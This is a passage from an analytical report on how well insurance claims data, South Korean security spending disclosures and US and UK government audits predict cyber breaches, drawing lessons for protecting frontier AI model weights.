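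Other results also suggest that the signals partly measure how well a company is run. A seven-day target for fixing high-severity flaws had a stronger signal than the same target for critical flaws, which are worse. Fixing the lesser flaws seems unlikely to protect a company more. A likelier explanation is that only a very well-organised company, one of the 24%, tries to fix them that quickly. Similarly, the operations centre with more capabilities had a weaker signal than the basic one.

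Marsh McLennan also treated some results as causal more readily than others. Requiring multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for administrators had a signal strength of 0.85, meaning that firms with this control had events about 18% more often than firms without it. Marsh McLennan interpreted this as no discernible effect, yet treated values above 1 as evidence that a control works. Firms that required multifactor authentication for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data had a combined signal strength of 1.44. That fits the sensible view that attackers will use whichever login lacks protection, but firms that protect all three are probably also more careful in general.

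The company has a commercial interest in these results because it sells advice on controls, arranges the insurance that requires them and planned to use the findings in its own model of cyber losses. The results may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them without the underlying data.

### Why the ranking changed in 2025

The follow-up study, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), focuses more on how thoroughly companies use their controls. It reports that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Organisations with phishing-resistant multifactor authentication were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with other kinds. An example is a hardware key that works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture anything useful.

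The study also covered endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches individual computers for signs of an intruder. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with EDR was associated with a further 10% reduction in the likelihood of a breach. If each 10% reduction applies to the remaining risk, firms with EDR on all their machines would be 19% less likely to have a breach than firms with it on half. Firms that let the software block suspicious activity also did better, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). A yes-or-no question about whether a company has EDR would not capture either difference.

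Marsh McLennan ranked response planning fifth in 2025, behind hardening, EDR, monitoring and staff training. Another version of its press release left out hardening and ranked planning fourth. Hardening was still ahead of planning in the fuller list, although some press coverage presented planning as the new leader.

Response planning did not rank in 2023 because Marsh McLennan did not test it. The firm tested only nine of its twelve categories of control that year, choosing those it expected to affect how often events happen rather than how much they cost. Planning appeared later because the firm tested more categories, so its appearance does not show that rehearsals have become more useful.

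Marsh McLennan also updates the questions as threats evolve, according to Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*, so a category with the same name may contain different questions. Adoption also rose between the studies. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of organisations with EDR rose from 82% to 91%, and that multifactor authentication approached universal use. Once nearly every company has a control, having it no longer distinguishes safe companies from unsafe ones, and how companies use it matters more.

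Wide adoption cannot be the whole explanation, because hardening had the strongest signal in 2023, when 96% of organisations already had it. A control's signal depends on which companies still lack it, and that group can change from year to year. A control can drop down the ranking and still be essential. Abandoning multifactor authentication because it no longer distinguishes firms would be a serious mistake.

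The newer percentages are also much smaller. On the 2023 scale, 13% is a signal strength of about 1.15 and 9% is about 1.10, both below every figure in the earlier top ten. The newer figures compare better and worse versions of a security programme, whereas the older ones compare having a control with lacking it. Improvements of this size are more relevant to a large company that already has the basics.

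It is unclear how a rehearsal would stop a break-in. Marsh McLennan says that planning leads companies to improve their other controls. Alternatively, a practised team may contain an intruder before the damage is large enough to claim for. In that case, rehearsals would reduce claims without reducing breaches, which is useful against ransomware but less so against someone who needs to copy a file only once.

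### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the British government, certifies organisations that have five kinds of basic control: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and security updates. At the scheme's tenth anniversary in October 2024, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, she presented this as proof that the scheme improves security.

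Anne W, head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which oversees the scheme, says in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the number comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. The provider has a business interest in the scheme, and the government wants more organisations to join. Neither the speech nor the article gives the number of claims or describes the uncertified organisations in the comparison.

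Earlier versions of the figure make it harder to believe that the controls explain the whole difference. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) put the reduction at 60% for small and medium-sized firms. The following year's review put it at 80%, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). As signal strengths, the three figures are 2.5, 5 and 12.5. The scheme has had the same basic set of controls since 2014, and they are unlikely to have become five times as effective in two years. A change in the customers or the comparison group is a better explanation, and so is chance if the number of claims was small.

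Certified organisations are also unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1%. They either chose to apply or had a customer who required it. The basic certificate is based on what DSIT, the British technology ministry, calls a verified self-assessment, and only the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes independent testing.

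The free policy may itself reduce claims. An organisation that receives insurance with a certificate may forget about it, while one that pays for a policy has probably thought about when to use it. A company may also buy cover because it expects trouble. Either difference would make certified organisations claim less often than those that buy cover, even if certification prevented no attacks.

The figure is also a poor guide to large companies. The free insurance is available only to British organisations that have an annual turnover below £20 million and certify the whole organisation, according to *How do you become cyber certified*, a guide from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. And the NCSC designed the scheme to stop internet attacks that use publicly known tools.

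A company worried about attacks by states has a better reason to adopt the same controls. Before the scheme began, government analysts investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that capable attackers were responsible. According to Anne W, the techniques were not cutting-edge, and at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The controls would have forced those attackers to try something harder, which a determined attacker with better tools could have done.

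### Ratings from outside a company

A security ratings firm scans a company's public systems for open connections, known flaws and signs of malware, and combines the results into a score. Because the score doesn't use the questionnaire, the company can't raise it just by changing its answers.

Pain and Romanosky (2026) write in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that these scores have some value in predicting incidents. Their report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, includes an analysis by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen. Ning describes a study that combined a large American broker's sales from 2019 to 2022 with records of incidents and outside security scores. In that study, companies with worse scores or past incidents were more likely to buy insurance, which supports the suspicion that buyers expect incidents.

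The scores did not significantly predict which applicants obtained cover, but applicants' own answers did. Ning cautions that smaller insurers may have no access to the scores, and that ratings firms sometimes revise them after an incident. Such revisions would make a score look better at predicting incidents in old data than it was at the time.

Even if a score predicts breaches well, fixing whatever lowered it won't necessarily prevent one. An old, unpatched server may be how attackers get in, or it may only be a sign that nobody is maintaining the network. A frontier lab's score also may not cover the systems that store its weights, since those should not be visible from the internet. The lab could have an excellent rating for its website and still let hundreds of employees copy the weights.

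Claims records show some of the exposed systems that criminals use. Coalition, an insurer that also sells security monitoring, found that 45% of ransomware claims in 2024 began with access through a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect remotely. Another 18% began through remote desktop software, which lets someone control a computer remotely. These figures, reproduced in Pain and Romanosky's report, are a good reason to check VPNs and remote desktop software early.

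Coalition's figures show where attackers commonly get in, but not how much risk devices such as VPNs add. If every insured company had a VPN, 45% of claims could begin there even if no company's VPN was worse than another's. Measuring the added risk would require the claim rates of companies with and without a given device, preferably companies with otherwise similar security. The figures therefore can't be used to calculate how many claims replacing a VPN would prevent.

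### Who is in the data and what they report

Claims data cover only companies that applied for insurance and were accepted. Pain and Romanosky describe a financial company that the insurer Allianz turned away because its network protections were inadequate. Companies like that are missing from the data, so the published differences between insured firms may be smaller than the differences across all firms. Worried companies are also more likely to apply, and the two kinds of selection don't offset each other predictably.

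Applying for insurance also leads companies to change their security. In a survey by Sophos, 76% of companies had increased their security investment in order to apply for cover. Sophos sells security products, so it benefits from this finding. If the finding is roughly right, many companies in the data adopted their controls shortly before answering the questionnaire. Some may have done so after an incident, so reverse causation is again a problem.

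Applicants have a reason to give favourable answers, since brokers and insurers use them to decide who gets cover. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, describe a court case in which an American health organisation, Cottage Health System, had told its insurer that its security was better than it was. It had left factory default settings in place and used systems so old that security updates were no longer available. Such answers make controls look less effective than they are. Products bought for show have the same effect in breach studies.

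A company can truthfully report that it has a security control and still give a misleading picture of its protection. The NAIC (2026), the association of American state insurance regulators, warns in slides that attackers routinely get around weak forms of multifactor authentication, such as codes sent by text message. It also describes intruders who switch off EDR tools early in an attack. Two companies could both report having EDR when only one of them would notice that the tool had stopped working.

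Claims also don't match breaches exactly. Some cyber policies cover the improper collection of personal data, which can lead to a claim even if nobody broke in. A break-in may not lead to a claim if it costs less than the deductible, which is the part of a loss that the company pays itself.

The claims data can help a company choose between options it has priced itself, such as extending EDR to its remaining machines or buying another product. None of the figures here include what the controls cost, so a company cannot calculate the return on its security budget from them alone, although Marsh McLennan suggests that clients can use its results to model that return.

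### Why spies rarely appear

Cyber insurance mainly covers costs that arise quickly and can be invoiced. Policies typically pay for interrupted business, data recovery and legal liability, and average crisis costs, such as investigators and lawyers, make up about half of claims expenses. An unnoticed theft causes none of these costs, and even a lab that discovered a theft of its weights might claim only for the investigation. The claims database would then record a fairly ordinary claim and might omit the loss of the model itself.

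The cost of stolen secrets is hard to estimate even with methods that don't rely on claims. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Alma Economics, based on modelling and case studies, that attempts to steal intellectual property and other knowledge cost Britain between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024. That range is too wide to help much in setting a budget.

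Claims data also leave out some state attacks that victims notice, because policies exclude them. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has required exclusions for some state-backed attacks since 2023. Pain and Romanosky report that cyber policies typically do not cover losses from state-sponsored attacks, because it is hard to establish who was responsible and the losses could be enormous. Some insurers still cover hostile activity that falls short of war, so whether a particular theft is covered depends on the policy's wording.

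These exclusions give victims less reason to report a state attack to their insurer, and less reason to identify the attacker as a state. Marsh McLennan's 2023 data included notices without an insured loss, so it may include a few such attacks. However, the broker Willis Towers Watson found that its clients' policies covered 92% of the potential losses they reported. Pain and Romanosky cite this as evidence that insurers pay, but it could also mean that companies seldom report losses they know are excluded. A low claim rate among companies with strong controls is therefore almost no evidence that those controls stop spies.

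### What insurers charge and how much they will pay

If companies with a control reliably make fewer claims, an insurer can profit by offering them a lower price, whether or not the control causes the difference. Prices are therefore a useful test of how far insurers trust these correlations. At the rates in the 2023 study, a company without hardening would have events more than five times as often as one with it. If the events cost the same, a premium based on expected losses would also be more than five times as high for the company without hardening.

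Actual prices have varied much less with security. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters, the people who assess and price risks, in the Lloyd's market. The underwriters gave discounts for their overall impression of a company's security, but could not quantify the value of any single control. One said that good logs would not earn even a 10% discount. Woods and Moore also cite research finding that 45% of the pricing formulas insurers filed with American regulators did not account for information security.

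That evidence dates from 2019 or earlier, and insurers became stricter after ransomware losses rose. Marsh McLennan's twelve categories of control became minimum requirements for cover. Insurers seem confident that companies without these controls are bad risks, since they refuse to cover them. They seem less sure how risk differs among companies that meet the minimum. In the study that Ning describes, which covers sales up to 2022, outside security scores had no meaningful influence on premiums.

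Competition may partly explain the low discounts. Woods and Moore report that brokers sent applicants to the insurers with the easiest application procedures, so an insurer that asked harder questions could lose business. They also note that most controls cost far more than the discount they could earn. Low discounts are therefore weak evidence that controls fail, but they are a good reason to doubt that insurers have precise private estimates of what each control is worth.

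Insurers protect themselves mainly by limiting how much they will pay, especially to large companies. They do this partly because they fear that one attack could hit many customers at once, and partly because they have doubts about individual customers. Pain and Romanosky acknowledge that the limits may be too low to give some large clients meaningful protection. A lab's policy therefore doesn't show that the insurer judged its weights to be safe. An insurer whose policy has a low limit and excludes state attacks would lose little if a government stole the weights.

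## Comparing disclosed budgets with breaches in South Korea

Since 2022, South Korea has required many companies to publish their annual security spending, so researchers can compare breaches with the money spent on security rather than the number of controls in place. Three of the country's largest security spenders, SK Telecom, KT and Coupang, disclosed major breaches in 2025, and government investigators published detailed accounts of how each happened.

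### The disclosure rule

Each company must report its security spending, number of dedicated security staff and security activities. According to DigitalToday (2026), the rule covered 693 companies in 2026. Asia Economy reports that 526 of them are listed companies with revenue of at least 300 billion won, or about $220 million. The others include telecom operators, data centres, large hospitals, cloud providers and online services with at least a million daily users. Companies must file by 30 June each year or face a fine of up to 10 million won, about $7,000. The Ministry of Science and ICT plans to extend the rule to all listed companies.

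Checks on the figures are recent. Asia Economy reported that the ministry planned to start verifying submissions in July 2026. MLex's *Samsung, SK Telecom, Naver among firms facing South Korea cybersecurity-disclosure checks* describes an audit of 40 companies' 2025 disclosures, including those of all five companies compared below.

The ministry's first analysis overstated 2021 security spending by Samsung, the country's biggest spender, by a factor of about four. Cha's *Top Information Security Investors are Samsung Electronics, KT, and Coupang* reported the ministry's figure as 693.9 billion won. Asia Economy's *Major Companies' Average Annual Information Security Investment*, based on later data, gives 171.7 billion once a misplaced decimal point in the article is corrected. The total for all companies fell by 521 billion won between the two reports, almost exactly the reduction for Samsung.

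### What five companies spent

Amounts in the table are in billions of won. At the exchange rate The Korea Times (2025) used, 100 billion won is about $73 million.

| Company | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of IT spending, 2024 → 2025 | Dedicated staff, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | 171.7 | 243.5 | 297.4 | 347.8 | 412.1 | 5.2% → 3.6% | 1,015 → 1,133 |
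| KT | 102.1 | 103.5 | 121.8 | 125.0 | 127.5 | 6.3% → 6.3% | 290 → 317 |
| SK Telecom with SK Broadband | 86.1 | 78.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 143.4 | 4.4% → 6.7% | 337 → 526 |
| Coupang | 53.5 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 88.9 | 134.9 | 4.6% → 5.2% | 211 → 370 |
| LG Uplus | 29.2 | 44.2 | 63.2 | 82.8 | 96.6 | 7.4% → 7.7% | 293 → 351 |

Including SK Broadband, SK Telecom's fixed-line subsidiary, makes the figures comparable with those of KT and LG Uplus, which run mobile and fixed-line networks in one company. The 2025 amounts for the carriers come from Yun, *Three Major Telecom Companies Invested 367.5 Billion Won in Information Security*, Coupang's from Kim (2026), *Coupang Invested 130 Billion Won in Information Security Last Year*, and Samsung's from 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 작년 정보보호 투자 4121억…공시 이후 최대*. KT's 2023 figure and LG Uplus's 2021 figure are their three-year totals minus the other two years. The table uses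 the 2024 amounts as later revised by Samsung and Coupang.

Security's share of Samsung's IT spending fell sharply in 2025 because IT spending rose by 71% while the security budget grew by 18.5%. The share can also depend on whether a company buys or builds its security tools. In Bizhankook's *Domestic Companies' Information Security Investment Falls Short of Global Standards*, the internet company Naver said its share looks low because it builds many of its own security systems.

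The Korea Times reported that 585 companies spent 0.13% of revenue and about 6.1% of their IT spending on security in 2024. Both figures are well below the 0.69% and 10.9% that IANS found in its 2025 survey. Korean companies may spend less, but the gap may also reflect how the data were collected, since nearly all of the 585 companies had to report, whereas security chiefs chose whether to answer the IANS survey.

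### Known breaches

| Company | When | What the intruder took or reached | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | August 2021 to April 2025 | SIM data of 23.2 million users | Internet-connected server holding readable passwords |
| KT, small base stations | October 2024 to September 2025 | Identifiers of 22,227 users, 368 of whom lost money | Copied credentials from KT's own equipment |
| KT, internal servers | Discovered by KT in March 2024 | 94 infected servers; full loss unknown | Flaws in a website for roaming and rentals |
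| LG Uplus | Early 2023 | Personal information | Not established here |
| LG Uplus | Investigated in 2025 | Account details of staff and partners | Apparently a partner's employee; investigators could not trace the route |
| Coupang | Discovered in November 2025 | Data on about 37.5 million people | Signing key taken by a former developer |
| Samsung Electronics | Disclosed in March 2022 | Source code for Galaxy devices | Outside hacking group |

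### SK Telecom

An intruder entered SK Telecom's network on 6 August 2021 and copied the SIM data of all its subscribers on 18 April 2025, more than three and a half years later. According to the investigators' final account, reported in Asia Economy's *Government*, the intruder got into a management server connected to the internet, which held passwords for other servers in readable text. By December 2021 the intruder had used those passwords to reach the servers that identify customers to the phone network. There the intruder installed BPFDoor, a hidden program for controlling a machine remotely. The stolen data came to 9.82 gigabytes, about a hundredth the size of a one-terabyte file of model weights.

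SK Telecom lacked several basic controls. CyberInsider reports that it had not properly separated its internet-facing and management networks, and that anyone who reached the subscriber database could query it without logging in. Some machines still had a flaw for which a fix had been available since 2016. SK Telecom also left its SIM authentication keys unencrypted, while LG Uplus had encrypted its own since 2011 and KT since 2014.

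SK Telecom also missed a chance to end the intrusion early. According to Asia Economy's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW* (2025), the company noticed unauthorised access to a subscriber server in February 2022 but did not check the server for malware. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) fined the company more than SK Telecom and SK Broadband's combined security budget for 2024.

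Many experts suspect a Chinese state group, although investigators have not named one. The Korea Times' *27 mil. user records leaked in SK Telecom data breach* (2025) reports that Red Menshen, a group based in China, has been the main user of BPFDoor, and that the security firm Trend Micro calls the program state-sponsored. The intruder demanded no ransom. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity adviser to South Korea's president, argued that a thief who wanted money would probably have put the data up for sale.

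Investigators finally concluded that BPFDoor was on SK Telecom's servers in December 2021, before its source code leaked in 2022. The intruder therefore probably belonged to the small group that already had the program, though this does not prove that a government ordered the operation. The main objection, that anyone could use BPFDoor after the leak, seemed stronger in May 2025, when investigators still dated the first infection to June 2022.

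Investigators may never know the full loss. At the time of the interim findings, they had firewall logs only from December 2024 onwards, so they could not tell whether data had left the network before then.

### KT

KT had two intrusions that investigators treated separately. One used femtocells, small base stations that improve the phone signal in homes and offices. PIPC (2026) found that hackers copied the credentials of lost KT femtocells into their own devices, which connected to KT's network from October 2024 to September 2025. Customers' phones connected to these devices, and the hackers intercepted the codes that confirm mobile payments. They stole about 240 million won, or $175,000, from 368 people. KT noticed after customers complained.

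The missing controls were again fairly ordinary. KT's femtocell certificates were valid for ten years, and KT did not block connections from foreign internet addresses or other carriers. MLex (2025) also reports that the femtocells all used the same certificate and that the attackers could turn off encryption between the devices and the core network.

The other intrusion infected KT's internal servers with BPFDoor and other malware. KT discovered it in March 2024, did not report it, and deleted logs from ten servers during a government check in April 2025. PIPC could not determine what the intruder had done on the 38 servers it examined because the relevant logs were gone. The ministry's team found 94 infected servers in total, compared with 28 at SK Telecom, according to Asia Economy's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses*.

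The payment fraud looks like ordinary crime, but a state could be behind the server infections. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister at the science ministry, said the infections resembled those at SK Telecom but that he could not conclude the attacker was the same. He also could not say whether a state was responsible or someone else had used BPFDoor after its code became public. The evidence of state involvement is therefore weaker for KT than for SK Telecom.

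### A former employee at Coupang

A former developer who had helped build the login system at Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, stole customer data from the company. Asia Economy's *Coupang Data Breach of 33.67 Million Records* (2026) explains that Coupang's servers admit a user who presents a digital pass signed with a secret key. The developer took a signing key and used it to forge passes. An automated tool then collected the data through 2,313 internet addresses and viewed the page of delivery addresses about 148 million times.

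The developer left in December 2024, and Coupang did not immediately replace the key. It learned of the theft in November 2025, when the developer emailed the company. According to Asia Economy's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine*, staff could read signing keys they did not need for their work, and Coupang had failed to act on abnormal traffic. It also could not check whether it had issued a given pass. Investigators have not suggested that a state was involved, and PIPC said the breach did not require sophisticated hacking. Coupang's parent company disputes parts of the ministry's account. It complains that 50,000 views of customers' door codes involved only 2,609 accounts (Financial News, 2026).

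Replacing one key when its owner left would probably have stopped this theft, while a bigger budget for keeping outsiders off the network would have done little to prevent it. A frontier lab has the same problem with any credential that gives access to its weights and still works after its owner leaves.

### What five companies can show

These cases show that a large security budget is not enough to prevent a breach. KT was the country's second-largest security spender from 2021 to 2023. Coupang spent more than any other retailer and held government-backed security certificates.

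But we cannot estimate from these five companies how much an extra billion won of security spending reduces the chance of a breach on average. All five have had a breach, so there is no unbreached company to compare them with, and four are of interest largely because investigators examined them after a breach. The companies also differ in size, business and what an attacker could steal from them.

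Even the three carriers, which are fairly similar, show no clear link between security spending and breaches. SK Telecom devoted the smallest share of IT spending to security in 2024 and lost the most customer data, but the intruder entered in 2021, when SK Telecom and SK Broadband together spent nearly three times as much on security as LG Uplus. By then, LG Uplus had already been encrypting its SIM keys for ten years. KT spent more than either competitor and had more infected servers than SK Telecom. LG Uplus had the highest share in 2024, but it reinstalled or scrapped affected servers before PIPC could investigate, so its losses can't be compared with the others'.

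A larger study could use the hundreds of other companies that disclose their budgets, but nobody appears to have published a regression relating those budgets to breaches. *An impact of information security investment on information security incidents* (2016) predates the rule. It used survey data from Korean organisations and a Poisson regression, which models how often an event occurs. Its abstract says the researchers expected investment to reduce incidents, but it gives no estimate of the effect.

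Such a study would also need better breach records. In early 2025, the intrusions at SK Telecom and KT were not yet public. A regression run then would have counted both companies as large spenders that had avoided these breaches, although intruders had already been inside both networks.

Asia Economy's *This Year's Information Security Disclosure Companies Invest 2.4 Trillion Won* (2025) reports that spending grew by 48.3% at companies that had disclosed for four consecutive years and by 13.8% at those that had disclosed for two. The ministry took this as a sign that longer disclosure leads to more investment. However, four annual reports cover three years of growth, and two cover only one. If 48.3% is the growth over the whole period, it is about 14% a year, almost the same as in the other group.

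### Spending after the breaches

The disclosed budgets are also consistent with reverse causation, in which breaches lead to spending. SK Telecom and SK Broadband increased their combined security budget by 54% in 2025, and SK Telecom's own budget rose by 70%. After its breach, SK Telecom pledged 700 billion won over five years, or 140 billion a year.

LG Uplus also raised its security spending after its 2023 incidents, which investigators had partly blamed on low investment and a shortage of specialists. Asia Economy's *The Three Major Telecom Companies Spent 202.7 Billion KRW on Security* reports that the company promised to raise its budget to about 100 billion won a year. Its spending rose by 43% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, and its security staff grew from 117 in 2022 to 293 in 2024. Investigators still confirmed another leak in 2025.

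Coupang's budget rose by 52% in 2025, but the increase is weaker evidence of reverse causation because the company discovered its breach only in November, when it had presumably spent most of that year's money. Its total IT spending also rose by 34% that year, and the SK Telecom breach in April may have worried other companies too. KT's budget grew by only 2%, perhaps because its femtocell breach became public in September, when KT had already committed most of the year's budget.

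Penalties may also push companies to spend more after a breach. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that a law passed in February 2026 raised the maximum fine for serious or repeated breaches from 3% of revenue, the limit that applied to Coupang, to 10%. Future spending increases may reflect fear of fines as much as any change in the threat.

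## Reading government audits and attack tests

South Korea's disclosures show what companies spend on security, but include no independent auditor's rating of how well they are protected. The US federal government has published both spending and auditors' ratings for its large agencies, along with the incidents those agencies reported. Foreign intelligence services also attack these agencies, so in that respect the agencies resemble a frontier lab more than most hospitals and retailers do.

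### What the auditors measure

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security programme every year. The agency's inspector general, a watchdog independent of its managers, does the evaluation or hires an outside auditor. Evaluators use a standard list of questions, most recently the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) from the White House budget office (OMB) and the inspectors general's council (CIGIE).

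Auditors rate the answers on a five-level scale. At level 1, an agency deals with problems as they arise. At level 2 it has written policies, at level 3 it follows them consistently, at level 4 it also measures how well they work, and at level 5 it keeps improving them. Level 4 is the usual threshold for an effective programme.

An agency's scores can vary widely between areas. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration reached level 5 for incident response in fiscal 2025 but only level 2 in six of the other nine areas. One of the six was identity and access management, which determines who can log in to what. That area had got worse since the previous audit, according to the SBA Office of Inspector General's *Report 26-10* (2026).

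A good overall rating can also hide an important gap. The Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General rated the agency level 4 overall for the same year, but found deficiencies in data loss prevention, the detection or blocking of sensitive files as they leave the network. A lab with the same results would be rated effective despite a weakness in one of the controls that matter most for model weights.

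The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compares these ratings across government. Inspectors general rated 18 of 23 large civilian agencies "not effective" in 2021 and 15 in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. Because most agencies received this rating, it does little to identify which one is most likely to have a breach. Agencies and inspectors general also told GAO that some of the metrics were not useful.

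GAO's own audits each cover one subject. In November 2026 it reported on zero trust, an approach in which systems check every request for access, even one from inside the network. Most large agencies had complete plans, but only five had implemented the official guidance, according to FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026). GAO's *Information Security* lists the audit's 40 recommendations. The six for the departments of Agriculture and Commerce are all for better documents or plans, such as a written record of who is responsible for what at Commerce. A department could follow most of this advice without changing any computer settings, although it would struggle to check every request for access without knowing who its users are.

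Results also depend on what is audited. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reports that none of 24 agencies had fully addressed the practices GAO selected for protecting encryption against future quantum computers. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (June 2026) reports that three of eight systems at four agencies fully met the three cloud security practices GAO examined.

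Auditors also need the agency's cooperation. GAO reviewed the access that six agencies gave to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. It could not establish the full extent of that access or whether the agencies had followed security rules. The agencies had withheld records, and two disputed GAO's authority to investigate, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*.

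### Britain's independent assessments

Britain has a similar scheme, GovAssure, in which independent reviewers assess the government's critical IT systems. By August 2024 they had assessed 58 systems and found significant gaps, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. The office's full audit, *Government cyber resilience* (2025), reports that several fundamental controls were poorly developed, including keeping track of equipment and software, monitoring for attacks and planning the response to them. Departments were also running at least 228 old systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were.

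These gaps remained after large increases in funding. *Government cyber resilience*, in which Poland's state audit office (NIK) summarises the audit, gives £650 million for the 2011 cyber strategy, £1.9 billion for 2016 to 2021, and £2.6 billion announced in 2021, of which departments received £1.3 billion. Trendall (2025), in *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns*, reports that the government was going to miss its target of significantly hardening its critical functions against attack by 2025. This doesn't prove that the money was wasted, because the funding periods differ in length, only part of the money went to departments, and nobody knows how weak the systems would have been without it.

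The money achieved less than planned partly because of staffing, since funding a post gives a department no protection until someone fills it. In 2023–24, one in three government security posts was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, and in several departments more than half were vacant.

### How agencies divide their IT budgets

*Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017) compared IT spending with security incidents at 24 large agencies from 2012 to 2015, a total of 96 yearly observations. Its main measure was the share of an agency's IT spending over the previous five years that went on developing or modernising systems, rather than running and maintaining existing ones. This share averaged 23%.

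They compared each agency with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between agencies, such as how attractive their data are to attackers. They also adjusted for changes that affected every agency in the same year. A one-percentage-point increase in the share spent on new systems was associated with about 5% fewer incidents, or roughly 100 fewer a year at an agency with the average of 1,964 incidents. The later journal version, Pang and Tanriverdi's *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks*, which they revised in 2021, reports 5.6%.

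Nextgov's *Study pegs security benefits of new IT spending* told agencies to expect 5% fewer breaches for every 1% of funding they moved to new systems, but an agency would have to keep up the change for five years to get the full 5%. The spending measure covers five years, so moving one point of a single year's budget would raise it by only about 0.2 points, which corresponds to about 1% fewer incidents.

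The result concerns how agencies divide their IT money and is not evidence for larger security budgets. The same regression controls for total security spending, and higher spending was associated with more incidents. With everything else held constant, the model predicts about 15% more incidents when an agency's security spending doubles. The likely reasons are again better detection and reverse causation, which the model cannot rule out because spending and incidents come from the same year.

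The definition of an incident is also very broad. The table shows the main kinds of incident and how each changed with the share of spending on new systems.

| Kind of incident | Average per agency per year | Change with one point more for new systems |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,964 | 5% fewer |
| Mishandled paper records | 594 | 7% fewer |
| Policy violations, such as emailing personal data unencrypted | 441 | 7% fewer |
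| Lost, stolen or confiscated equipment | 367 | No clear change |
| Malicious software | 339 | 6% fewer |
| Phishing and similar deception | 159 | 9% fewer |

Paper records and missing equipment make up almost half of the total. Paper incidents fell slightly more than malicious software incidents, which is a reason to doubt that new systems caused the whole reduction. A modern database should have little effect on whether someone leaves a printed form on a train. Pang and Tanriverdi take the fall in paper incidents as a sign that old systems increase even non-computer risks. It seems more likely that agencies were improving their management in general, and that this led both to new systems and to more careful staff.

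They also used a separate database of publicly known breaches of personal information from 2005 to 2016. A larger share for new systems was associated with slightly fewer accidental disclosures, but not with any detectable difference in intentional breaches, such as hacking. Agencies had only about one intentional breach every five years, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, intentional breaches are the outcome closest to a theft of model weights, and the data show no clear benefit for them.

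The statistical model is also rather complex for 96 observations. It implies that an agency could cut its incidents by about 69% by spreading its workforce a little more widely across the country (a change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1). That is hard to believe, and the 5% figure comes from the same model. Replacing old systems is probably good for security, but a lab should not use 5% per point to calculate a budget.

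### The Office of Personnel Management

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced that foreign intruders had taken sensitive information on more than 22 million people. Much of it came from background checks for security clearances and could help a foreign intelligence service identify and recruit officials. US officials suspected China.

OPM's inspector general had identified serious weaknesses in the agency's security before OPM discovered the theft, and had been warning about its security since at least 2007. In November 2014 the inspector general reported that 11 major systems lacked a valid security authorisation, the formal approval a federal system needs to operate, and recommended that OPM consider shutting them down. None of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with a smart card.

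But the same audit improved OPM's rating for security management from a "material weakness" to a less serious "significant deficiency", because the agency was centralising its security staff. The intruders were already in the network by then. The auditors were right about the missing controls, but their rating moved in the wrong direction, partly because they gave credit for a reorganisation that had yet to produce much protection.

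OPM spent about $7 million a year on security at the time, which put it near the bottom of the large agencies. A typical agency in Pang and Tanriverdi's data spent about $50 million (the geometric mean, which limits the influence of the Pentagon's huge budget). But OPM was also small, with about 5,000 employees compared with about 22,000 at a typical agency. It spent about $1,400 per employee, which is low but not extraordinarily low compared with the typical $2,300. The budget looks much worse relative to what OPM was protecting, at about 32 cents a year for each person whose information the intruders took. Spending per employee would be a misleading benchmark for a frontier lab for the same reason.

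More money for new technology would not necessarily have stopped the theft. Congressional investigators found that a 30-year-old mainframe was too obsolete to encrypt the personnel database, but a Department of Homeland Security official told Congress that encryption would not have helped, because the intruders had valid login details and the system would have decrypted the data for them. Two-factor login would have hindered them more. OPM could have afforded this standard control on its existing budget, and the auditors had already told the agency that it was missing.

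### What testers found when they attacked

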